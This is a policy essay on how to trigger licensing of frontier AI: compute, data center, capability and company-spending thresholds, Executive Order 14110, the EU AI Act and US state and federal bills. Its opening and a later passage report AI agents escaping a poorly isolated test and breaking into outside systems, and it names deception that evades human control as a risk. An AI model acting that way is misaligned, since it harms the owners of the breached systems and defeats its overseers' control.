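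These break-ins did not require a customer or a public release. A license for medical or hiring uses would have been irrelevant, and a release license would have come too late for any model still in testing. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems would not have helped much either, because the Act largely excludes research and testing done before a system goes on the market. The Commons committee lists controls on internal deployment, training and containment among the gaps in British law, along with a power to stop dangerous activity and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

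A legislature could close part of this gap by adding tests of hacking ability to the list of licensed uses, much as the United States controls laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It would have to set a minimum capability for the rule to apply, which brings back the problem of measuring capabilities. Otherwise, every student who tried a chatbot on a security exercise would need permission. The rule would still not cover a model that broke into an outside system while working on something else.

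### What existing law already reaches

Wheeler argues that the government needs no new policy to punish fraud or discrimination by AI, since both are illegal however people commit them. He quotes Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, who said there was no AI exemption to existing laws. A lender that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a model made the decision, and so does someone who defrauds people with emails written by a chatbot.

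For harms that existing law doesn't cover, Wheeler proposes that a new federal agency set standards for the effects of all AI products, without licensing their developers. His model is the radio certification of electronic goods. Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy, had to meet limits on radio interference, but the rules did not specify its design.

This is a good reply where the harm is limited, the victim can find out who caused it, and that person or company can pay. It makes a separate license unnecessary for much everyday misuse. It is much weaker for an engineered epidemic or an offender whom the police can't identify or reach abroad.

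If a company's AI agents escape from a test and break into other systems, hacking laws may not apply, because they usually require someone to have intended the unauthorized access and the company may not have intended it. The victims can sue for negligence, but they would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and most of the evidence would be in the company's records.

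## Data centers as the trigger

A data center trigger attaches the license to the facility, so its operator has to apply. Even a model that its developer never releases runs on chips in a building, and the building is much easier to find than the model.

In late November 2026, the largest AI data center was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that its hardware can draw 1,246 megawatts and has the computing power of about 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for comparing sites with different hardware. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, and Oracle, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft own the next four. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, such sites cost tens of billions of dollars, and researchers can track them through satellite images and public permits.

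A company can hide a training method or a test score, but not a data center that uses as much electricity as San Diego. It also can't easily move the site abroad if the government refuses a license. Construction starts long before the first training run, which gives an agency time to decide. Few companies own large sites, so the agency would have few applicants.

A data center is an even cruder sign of danger than training compute. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that one site can run many workloads at once or serve several users. The same chips might train a hacking model one month and translate documents the next.

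### Licenses, customer checks and chip controls

People often discuss data center licenses together with two other duties, which affect different parties at different times.

| Duty | Who has to act | When | What the government gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center license | The operator | Before the site opens or hosts certain models | Power to keep the site closed or shut it down |
| Customer identification | The operator | When someone rents computing power | Knowledge of who is renting |
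| Chip export control | The seller | Before the chips leave the country | Power to block a shipment |

Customer identification comes from banking, where banks must verify who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions. A government can require the same of cloud companies, which rent out computing power, without licensing them.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that American export rules already require a license to send advanced chips to China. But an export license does not restrict what an American company does with the same chips in the United States.

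### Microsoft's licensed data centers

Microsoft's 2023 blueprint combines a data center license with customer checks and help in enforcing export controls. It sets no minimum size for a data center. A data center would need a license if it ran a highly capable model or an AI system that controls critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid.

The blueprint is inconsistent about whether licensing would cover data centers used for training. In one passage, it proposes licenses for data centers used for the "testing or deployment" of highly capable models, while a chart refers to training and deployment. Either way, an operator can't tell whether it needs a license until someone defines a highly capable model, which Microsoft left to others.

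To get a license, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and possibly comply with export controls. Once licensed, it would exchange threat information with the developer and the regulator, and identify the people using a model in sensitive cases. Microsoft also suggested that operators might report any use of computing power large enough to look like a major training run.

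For critical infrastructure, the data center operator would need a way to intervene if other controls failed. If an AI system managing a power grid started disconnecting neighborhoods for no reason, the grid company would first use the "safety brake" built into the system. If that failed, the data center operator could stop the system separately.

The data center license would also help enforce the model license. A developer would need permission for its model and would have to use a licensed data center, whose operator could check that the developer had permission. If an unlicensed start-up rented 20,000 chips for two months, the operator's report would alert the regulator. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that a malicious developer would not apply for a license, at least as long as training a dangerous model requires a large data center.

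GeekWire objected that Microsoft's approach could protect established companies from competition, since few others could match its nearly 350 employees working on AI governance. A compliance department is a minor expense for a site that costs tens of billions of dollars. The objection is stronger for a small cloud company that wants to host one highly capable open-weight model on a few hundred chips. Unless the license requirement had a minimum size, that company would need the same kind of license as Microsoft.

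An operator may also compete with its own customers. Microsoft sells AI products, so a duty to monitor large training runs on its cloud could give it an official reason to examine a rival's plans. A developer could avoid this by building its own data center if it could afford one.

### The cluster threshold in the 2023 executive order

Executive Order 14110 used size as its trigger and required a report instead of a license, for reasons that lie in its legal basis. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to tell the Commerce Department where it was and how much computing power it had. Until the department wrote its own definition, the rule covered clusters that met three conditions:

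- The machines were together in a single data center.
- Networking of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them.
- Their theoretical maximum speed for training AI was 10^20 operations per second.

The networking condition excludes buildings full of unconnected computers. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, so slow connections delay the training. But requiring 100 gigabits per second was not demanding even in 2023, since each server with graphics processors at Microsoft's Iowa site could handle 400.

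In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed raising the networking figure to 300, according to Mayer Brown (2024). Its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) would have required quarterly reports that included plans for the following six months. A company that no longer met the threshold would have had to keep reporting until it filed seven quarterly reports with nothing new. President Trump revoked the underlying order four months later.

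An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, so it would take about 100,000 of these chips to reach the speed threshold. The chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so 50,000 would be enough. The order did not specify which format to use. Either way, the threshold was far above the Iowa machine, whose 10,000 or so processors would have reached only about 3 percent of it even if all of them were A100s.

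### From cluster speed to model size

The cluster threshold and the order's threshold for models are linked by time:

training time = training compute / (cluster speed × utilization)

Utilization is the share of its maximum speed that a cluster achieves in practice. A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second needs 1 million seconds, or 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed. At 40 percent utilization, it needs about 29 days.

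| Cluster | Maximum speed (operations per second) | Time to reach 10^26 at 40 percent utilization |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the threshold | 10^19 | 289 days |
| At the threshold | 10^20 | 29 days |
| Colossus 2, if one run used the whole site | about 1.5 × 10^21 | 2 days |

A cluster threshold thus limits how quickly a developer can train a model, but not how large the model can be. A developer could reach 10^26 operations in under ten months on a cluster that nobody had to report, although the order would still have required the developer to report the model.

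A data center trigger is close to useless for specialized biology models. The order's threshold for these models was 10^23 operations, which 100 H100s can reach in 29 days at the same utilization. Licensing every site with 100 such chips would cover many universities and ordinary businesses.

### Reports on foreign customers

The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who rented computing power to train a large model that could help with malicious hacking. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to pass on the same information, verify each foreign customer's identity, and keep records such as the customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses.

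Until the department chose its own criteria, a training run counted only if it used more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the threshold. A foreign customer could therefore use a cluster just below the threshold, capable of 9 × 10^19 operations per second, and reach 10^26 operations in about 32 days at 40 percent utilization without the cloud company having to report it.

### Training across several sites

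Developers can also divide a training run among data centers. Each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites regularly combine what the copies have learned. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across multiple data centers, though the distances between the sites are not public.

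Splitting a training run across data centers can cause only a small loss of efficiency. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters across separate sites and kept more than 96 percent of the efficiency of a single site. Suppose a company has three data centers, each capable of 4 × 10^19 operations per second. None meets the order's threshold, but at 40 percent utilization and with a 4 percent efficiency loss, they could together perform 10^26 operations in about 25 days.

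This gap is less serious for the largest developers because their individual sites are very large. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites. Each would average more than 800 megawatts, far above the 2023 threshold. Epoch AI also expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts before they try this. A regulator could deal with smaller sites by adding up all the linked capacity one company owns.

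Adding up capacity is much harder when a customer deliberately splits a training run among several cloud companies, because each company sees only part of it. Kryś and colleagues suggest that the amount of data moving between the sites might reveal the run, but the companies would have to share information. New training methods also need far less communication, in some cases 500 times less. The computers that trained INTELLECT-1 were scattered across the internet and synchronized only once every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues add that work on customer identification is not advancing fast enough to deal with this.

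INTELLECT-1 is an example of decentralized training, in which many people contribute computing power. Its supporters want to remove the central coordinator, which would leave a regulator with no operator to license. The largest models trained this way by mid-2025 were small, at about 10 billion parameters, and did worse on tests than ordinary models of similar size. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that such projects are growing about 20-fold a year but are unlikely to gather as much computing power as the leading companies this decade. For now, a license for large data centers would miss few of the most capable models, though it would not cover those trained by hobbyists.

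### Running models, doing science and renting abroad

A data center that only runs finished models could still meet the order's threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that the duty to report came from possessing the hardware, which an owner can use to train or run models. That makes sense for a reporting rule, because the owner could switch to training without changing the building. But if the same threshold required a license, a company that wanted to serve more chatbot users would have to wait for permission even if it never trained a model.

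A government worried about new capabilities has little reason to license a data center that only runs older models. But if it is worried about agents that break into other systems, running the model is the dangerous part, and Microsoft's version of the license is right to include it.

How close a scientific supercomputer comes to the threshold depends on which operations are counted. El Capitan, which simulates nuclear weapons at an American national laboratory, performs about 1.8 × 10^18 operations per second on the standard test, which uses long, precise numbers. That is less than 2 percent of the threshold. With the shorter numbers used in AI, its theoretical maximum is roughly 4 × 10^19, or 40 percent. By the second measure, a machine two and a half times as large would meet the threshold even if it were used only for nuclear weapons simulations. An exemption for scientific work would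 be reasonable, but it would have to depend on usage records, because the same machine could train a language model.

Foreign data centers are harder for the United States to regulate. Epoch AI's list includes two in Malaysia that belong to the company DayOne. The United States can require a license to export chips to such a site, but that license does not by itself determine who later uses them over the internet. The order's customer rule would apply only if the provider was American or resold an American service. According to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the 2024 proposal applied only to "covered U.S. persons", and a company that rents a cluster abroad arguably doesn't possess it.

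### How many data centers the 2023 threshold would cover

Probably no AI data center met the threshold when President Biden signed the order, counting 16-bit operations. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 100,000 the following month. The record computing capacity has since doubled every seven months.

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's list had 99 sites, which together had 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing. The five sites with the most computing capacity together have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents and use 4.4 gigawatts, or about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, a site needs about 90 megawatts to meet the threshold. The other 94 sites average 120 megawatts, but a few large ones raise that average, and older chips provide less computing per megawatt. A reasonable guess is that 30 to 60 of the 99 sites would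 be covered.

The true number could be higher, because Epoch AI's list is incomplete. In September, *AI data centers* estimated that the 86 sites then listed held 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. The number could also be lower, because Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one site even if no fast network connects them, and the order would not group such unconnected buildings. An agency could still manage a few dozen licenses, since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees more than 90 power reactors.

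The number would soon rise. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. To cover only the five largest sites today, the threshold would have to be more than seven times as high as in 2023. But raising it would exempt data centers that can train more capable models than any that existed when the order was signed.

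Measuring power instead of operations would be simpler, since utilities know how much electricity they supply, but it would treat efficient and inefficient chips alike. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts for AI but only about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. That capacity is roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents at most, about a third of what the leading American sites would get from the same power.

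The US government now uses a power threshold for data centers, but to support projects rather than regulate them. A July 2025 executive order offers loans, grants, tax incentives and other support to projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). At the efficiency of the largest sites, 100 megawatts can run about 70,000 to 90,000 H100-equivalents, including cooling and other overhead. A data center just big enough to qualify for this support would fall slightly below the 2023 order's reporting threshold.

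## Company-based and combined triggers

A law can combine several triggers, such as compute and capability, so that one covers cases another misses. It can also base the trigger on the company that owns the model and the data center, rather than on either of them.

### Any, all, or one after another

An any-of rule requires a developer to get a license if its model meets at least one of several tests, while an all-of rule requires one only if the model meets every test. Adding a test can therefore only widen the coverage of an any-of rule and only narrow that of an all-of rule.

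Suppose a law has four tests whose errors are independent. Each test covers 70 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones.

| Rule | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 70% | 10% |
| Any of the four | 99.2% | 34.4% |
| All four | 24.0% | 0.01% |

In practice, different tests usually misclassify some of the same models. Parameters, training tokens, compute and cost all measure the size of a training run, so a small but dangerous model is likely to fall below the threshold on all four. Combining tests helps more when they measure different things, such as compute and the model's skill in biology.

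A sequence uses a cheap test to decide which models must take an expensive one. If developers plan 1,000 training projects a year and a thorough evaluation costs $500,000, testing every model costs $500 million. If a compute threshold first narrows the field to 20, testing costs $10 million. The sequence covers the same models as an all-of rule, so it also misses a dangerous model below the compute threshold. But it lets the law impose a light duty on developers whose models exceed the threshold and require a license only for models that then fail the evaluation.

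Under Executive Order 14110, a model counted as a "dual-use foundation model" only if it met every criterion in the definition. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, these included broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of applications. A model with 8 billion parameters fell outside the definition, however capable it was.

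Rules that require a developer to meet several conditions at once often include a minimum cost, to spare small developers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would cover a developer only if it has started training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the compute a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.1 years, $100 million will buy about 10^27 FLOP by 2030. A fixed spending minimum therefore works like a compute threshold that rises as chips get cheaper, while better training methods reduce the compute needed for a dangerous capability.

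### The Center for AI Policy's any-of test

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, wanted a federal authority that would monitor AI hardware and license frontier models. In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), the group praised the senators' plan but asked for specific criteria. It suggested counting a system as high risk if it passed any one of a list of thresholds.

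When the Center for AI Policy announced its launch on the forum LessWrong, people there argued about the thresholds for requiring a license. A model would need a license if it scored 70 percent on the MMLU test or if its developer trained it on more than 1 trillion tokens. There were also thresholds for training cost and number of parameters. Participants put the parameter threshold at either 70 billion or 80 billion.

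The center said its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. Critics answered that the token limit alone covered every Llama model except the two smallest versions of the first generation. They said it also covered Falcon, MPT, RedPajama, OpenLlama, Qwen and StarCoder, which all came from outside the few companies the center had in mind.

The token limit covered so much because it ignored model size. The smallest Llama 2 has 7 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26. Llama 2 also scored below 70 percent on MMLU in every size, but under an any-of rule, meeting one criterion is enough. Critics expected the problem to grow because developers of small open models deliberately train them on a lot of text so that they perform well and are cheap to run.

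The benchmark limit had a clearer rationale. Llama 2, then the best open model, scored 68.9 percent, and the center set the limit just above that, at 70 percent. It saw no point in regulating weaker models when anyone could download Llama 2, but thought someone might plausibly develop a stronger model into something dangerous. Critics replied that 70 percent was roughly the level of GPT-3.5, which they considered very far from catastrophic, and that dozens of modified versions of Llama 2 had already exceeded the limit.

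In response, Thomas Larsen, the center's executive director, dropped the token limit "for now". He defended a broad definition, saying it described the models the agency had authority over, not those it would restrict. Existing open models would be exempt, and new ones that were obviously harmless could be cleared through a fast-track form. He also planned to add lower tiers in which developers would only have to report.

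One critic predicted that an agency with so many applicants would either intrude on everyone or approve everything without checking. At the time, a search for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face found 3,276 models. If an official needed a working day for each fast-track form, 13 people could process that many in a year. The agency would need about 320 people for the more than 80,000 modified Llama models of late 2024. It could hire them, but every hobbyist who adjusted a model would still have to wait for an answer.

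A more sympathetic participant thought the law's broad reach was unavoidable. If training efficiency doubles every year, 10^24 operations will achieve in ten years what 10^27 achieve today. A threshold low enough to stop dangerous training would then affect most people who work with language models. On this view, the center's mistake was to promise that few developers would notice the law. Critics who thought language models posed no such danger had no reason to accept even a well-drafted threshold.

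The center's later model legislation replaced the list with tiers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill, a system counted as "medium-concern" if it was trained with at least 10^24 FLOP, and as "high-concern" if it had a capability that could pose major security risks or was at or very near the frontier. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train and would have fallen just below the medium tier.

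Meta's Llama 3.1 would have fallen in the model bill's middle tier. Training it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so Meta would have had to register in advance and run basic benchmark tests, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024). A full license application would have been required only from 10^26 FLOP. This design is much better than the 2023 list because it places requirements on middle-tier developers without making them wait for permission.

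### Compute, capability and risk in sequence

Koessler and colleagues use each kind of threshold for a different purpose. Compute thresholds identify models for scrutiny and early precautions, capability thresholds determine when a developer must add safeguards, and risk estimates help set the capability thresholds.

To get from a level of risk to a level of capability, someone has to model how a capability leads to harm. Suppose N groups try to make a biological weapon each year. Each succeeds with probability p0 without the AI model and p1 with it, and a successful group causes mass deaths with probability h. If society accepts at most R additional mass-casualty attacks a year, on average, the limit is

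N × (p1 − p0) × h ≤ R

With 20 groups, h at 50 percent and R at 1 in 1,000, the model may add at most 0.01 percentage points to each group's chance of success. If that chance was initially 0.01 percent, the capability threshold is a doubling of it. With 200 groups, the threshold falls to a one-tenth increase. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones, which is why Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not determine them.

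Even a rough calculation of this kind has advantages. It measures hacking and biology risks in the same units, so a regulator can see whether its rules are much stricter for one than the other. It also forces people to consider how likely a disaster is. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could possibly cause one, which can make thresholds too strict. And a company that fixes its acceptable risk in advance can't easily decide, after expensive training, that whatever risk it found is acceptable, though it does gain a reason to make its estimates come out low.

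Other industries often use two risk thresholds instead of one. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. An AI agency could refuse a license above the upper threshold, grant it below the lower one, and attach conditions in the middle.

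Koessler and colleagues write mainly about decisions that companies make for themselves. But they mention that crossing a risk threshold could require a company to notify a regulator, which might have a veto or have to give permission. That addition would turn their scheme into a license.

### The case for a company-based trigger

During the LessWrong dispute, one participant suggested a simpler rule covering any organization that spent more than $100 million on computing for AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the fullest argument for this kind of trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They propose regulating large AI developers based on characteristics of the company, regardless of which models it builds.

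Ball and Ramakrishnan want a company-based trigger, in which a fact about the company, such as its spending, sets off the duties. Under the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, the company would have held the license, but a model like GPT-4 would have made it necessary.

They share the usual doubts about training compute and add two questions that a law would have to settle. The first is whether every conversation adds to a model's training compute if the model keeps learning from its users after release. The second is whether a small model is covered if its developer trained it using a better design that a large model discovered. Legislatures could answer these questions, but different states might answer them differently, so the same model could be regulated in California but not in New York.

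They object that capability triggers give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would make them subject to the law. This would be especially harmful now, because the public depends on the companies for most of what it knows about their models. Using compute to decide who must test, as Koessler and colleagues suggest, partly solves the problem, because developers can no longer avoid regulation by declining to test, though they may still test halfheartedly.

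Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, yet both could pass under a rule that requires each to be examined separately. For example, one might be a skilled autonomous agent with no secret knowledge of biology, and the other a weak model that has learned from dangerous unpublished data.

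The paper compares AI companies to banks. A pill doesn't normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so drug regulators can approve it as a product. A bank's products can turn risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the bank, so regulators supervise the whole institution. AI services are more like a bank's products, because their safety depends on continuous monitoring and people keep finding new ways around the safeguards.

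The break-in at Hugging Face strengthened this argument because the danger came from many OpenAI agents and a badly isolated test environment. A company-based rule would have covered OpenAI before the test began, but it would have helped only if it included sensible testing requirements.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative statutory trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to do so in the current one. The research must aim, expressly or foreseeably, at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason about as well as a typical person. They also allow for other amounts, for a test based only on spending on compute, and for combined triggers that require meeting either any or all of several conditions. As an intermediate step, a law could apply company-wide duties to any developer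 that has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP.

A spending threshold gives companies good advance notice, since they know their budgets before they start training. It also exempts start-ups, and a legislature can follow which companies spend billions more easily than it can follow training methods. But whether a company reaches $1 billion can depend on how the law counts its spending. Suppose a company buys $3 billion worth of chips and uses half of their capacity for research. If the law counts purchases when the company makes them, it has spent $1.5 billion that year and is covered. If the law spreads the cost over five years, the figure is $300 million a year, and the company is exempt unless it spends another $700 million on salaries and other research costs.

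Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what covered companies should have to do. Their examples range from disclosure to the oversight that nuclear plants receive, which includes operating licenses. If a license covered a whole AI company, revoking it because of one dangerous model could also shut down a translation service that millions of people use, so officials might hesitate to revoke it even with good reason.

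### New entrants, spin-offs and foreign developers

A spending threshold is meant to exempt small companies, so it would miss a small company that builds something dangerous. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, $1 billion would buy about 14 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. A start-up could therefore train a model above the compute threshold in most American laws for a small fraction of that sum. Counting planned spending would cover a well-funded new company in its first year, but would still miss one efficient enough to stay below the spending threshold.

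Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating the largest companies will be necessary but inadequate if models well behind the frontier can help many people make biological weapons. A separate company-based rule might work for a while, they write, if only a few smaller firms were building such models. After that, governments might consider strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models, but these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They admit that they have no very good answer, and put more hope in protecting critical infrastructure against attack.

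A large company could also try to split its research among subsidiaries that each spend $900 million. Courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic. Banking law treats companies under common control as one, and labor law can combine businesses that operate as a single enterprise. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

That reply works for sham subsidiaries but not for real departures. If 30 researchers leave a leading company and start their own with $200 million from investors, nobody controls both firms. The new company would start out exempt from the rules, even though its staff know how to build the most capable models.

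The techniques for combining companies don't solve the problem of foreign developers. An American agency can demand accounts from a company that sells services in the United States, but it has much less power over a foreign laboratory that publishes a model's weights and has no American office or customers. A laboratory in a country with cheaper engineers could also do the same research for less than $1 billion. To regulate such models, the government would have to regulate the American companies that host them, and a rule based on the developer's spending gives it no power to do so.

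### The laws in force

The European Union and three American states have laws on the most capable general-purpose models, and all four laws start from compute. Maldonado compares their definitions in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

| Law | Compute test | Company test | Other routes in or out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk | None | The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate other models |
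| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Strictest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | None |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Follows California | None, since the amendments removed the coverage of distilled models |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Follows California | None |

None of these laws requires a license, so a developer that meets their requirements doesn't have to wait for an official to approve its model. The three states require transparency, safety planning and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In the European Union, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

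The European rule is more flexible than the American ones. A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, which corrects for wasteful training that uses a lot of compute without producing much capability. The Commission can also designate models below the compute threshold, to account for efficient training. Both depend on the Commission's judgment, so the threshold gives developers less certainty than it seems to. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the European regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

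California's strictest duties apply only to developers that have both a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford a compliance department, but a poor guide to whether its models are dangerous. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product would have only the lighter duties, however capable its unreleased models were. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it as soon as it spent $1 billion in a year.

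New York's original law covered distilled models but had a minimum compute cost of $100 million. The amendments replaced both provisions with California's wording. Companies now have similar definitions to follow in all three states, but the state laws no longer have any provision that deals directly with distillation.

Maldonado thinks none of these thresholds has a strong technical basis. She wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. That would tie the law more closely to the harm it is supposed to prevent, but the center would first have to solve the measurement problems that led legislatures to choose compute.

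### Federal proposals in 2026

The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, combines compute with the size of the company. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, each of which adds to the duties of the one below:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
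- A large frontier developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and undergo an annual audit.
- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must hire an independent verification organization to assess whether its precautions are adequate.

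The bill requires verifiers to obtain a license to assess the largest AI companies, but the government does not decide in advance what those companies may build. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a licensed verifier sees the developer's full operations and, every six months, sends its assessment to the developer and the government at the same time.

The secretary of commerce can still suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 90 days after finding in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and can renew the order only with a fresh finding. The secretary can issue a provisional order sooner, but it expires after 45 days. Catastrophic risk means, among other conditions, a material risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The secretary has to justify the order at a hearing if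 the developer asks for one, and the developer can also challenge it in court.

This emergency power adds a third trigger, evidence of danger, to compute and company size, although the secretary can use the power against a frontier developer of any size. It would also be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore apparently prevent officials from using export controls for that purpose, though perhaps not for others, such as keeping a model from a foreign army.

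The bill's weak point is that the official in charge of the thresholds may raise them but not lower them. That suits a law meant for a few leading companies, but it prevents the official from extending the thresholds to efficient models that stay below 10^26 FLOP, such as most of the Claude models of 2026. Anthropic would still be covered if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but its duty to publish a report on each frontier model would not extend to the models below it.

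The draft Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal, uses the same compute threshold as the states. It also adds a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A start-up with little revenue and a very large model would therefore not count as a frontier developer under the federal draft, although it has some duties in California.

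Anthropic, which has circulated a draft bill, favors a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. This would bring in efficient models from rich companies without adding many small developers. It would not cover a dangerous model from a small developer.

Three invented developers show how much the choice of rule matters. All of them offer their models in Europe and California.

- A start-up has $20 million in revenue and spends $150 million a year on AI. Its largest model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP.
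- A software company has $20 billion in revenue and spends $2 billion a year on AI. Its largest model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP.
- A small laboratory has no revenue and spends $5 million a year. It distilled a general-purpose model with 10^24 FLOP that can help novices make a biological weapon.

| | Start-up | Software company | Small laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered, unless it rebuts the presumption | Covered, unless it rebuts the presumption | Only if the Commission designates the model |
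| California SB 53 | Lighter duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Lowest tier | Not covered | Not covered |

The small laboratory has the only model of the three that is known to be dangerous, and none of the American rules covers it. The European Commission could designate the model, but it would have to learn about the danger first. A legislature could add a capability test as a trigger that is sufficient on its own, so that the law would cover a dangerous model whatever its size or its owner's budget. But every developer of a general-purpose model would then have to run the test to find out whether the law applied, and compute and company thresholds are supposed to avoid that expense.

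## Why the 2023 executive order required reports instead of licenses

The United States government first applied a compute threshold to AI developers in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Like later American laws, the order would not have covered the small laboratory's model. Altman, Microsoft and two senators had called for licenses in the preceding six months, but the order only required developers above the threshold to send information to the Commerce Department. They could keep training while officials read it.

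### What developers had to report

The reporting duty applied to any company that was developing a potential "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines these as models that perform very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model qualified even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

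That is a capability trigger, and in 2023 nobody could apply it reliably. Section 4.2 of the order set interim thresholds of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models. Anderljung and colleagues had offered the 10^26 figure as an example that July. The secretary of commerce had to consult the departments of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence, then replace the thresholds with technical conditions and update those regularly.

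Companies had to describe their training plans, report who owned and held the model's weights, and explain how they protected both the training and the weights. They also had to report results from red-teaming. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology had written guidance on such tests, companies only had to report results from any tests they had run on biological weapons, software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not allow the Commerce Department to stop a training run because of a bad result.

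The legal basis for the reporting requirement was the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War. The Institute for Law & AI identifies section 705 as the main provision. It lets the president demand the information needed to administer the act. The Commerce Department had used it mostly for one-time surveys of industries that matter to defense, and had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. An indefinite reporting duty was therefore unusual.

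Some Republican officials, libertarian commentators and industry groups questioned whether the order was legal, arguing among other things that the act concerns production, not restriction. The institute considers these arguments dubious but sees possible executive overreach. It notes that President George H. W. Bush objected in 1992 to using section 705 on American businesses in peacetime.

### The proposed rule and the end of the order

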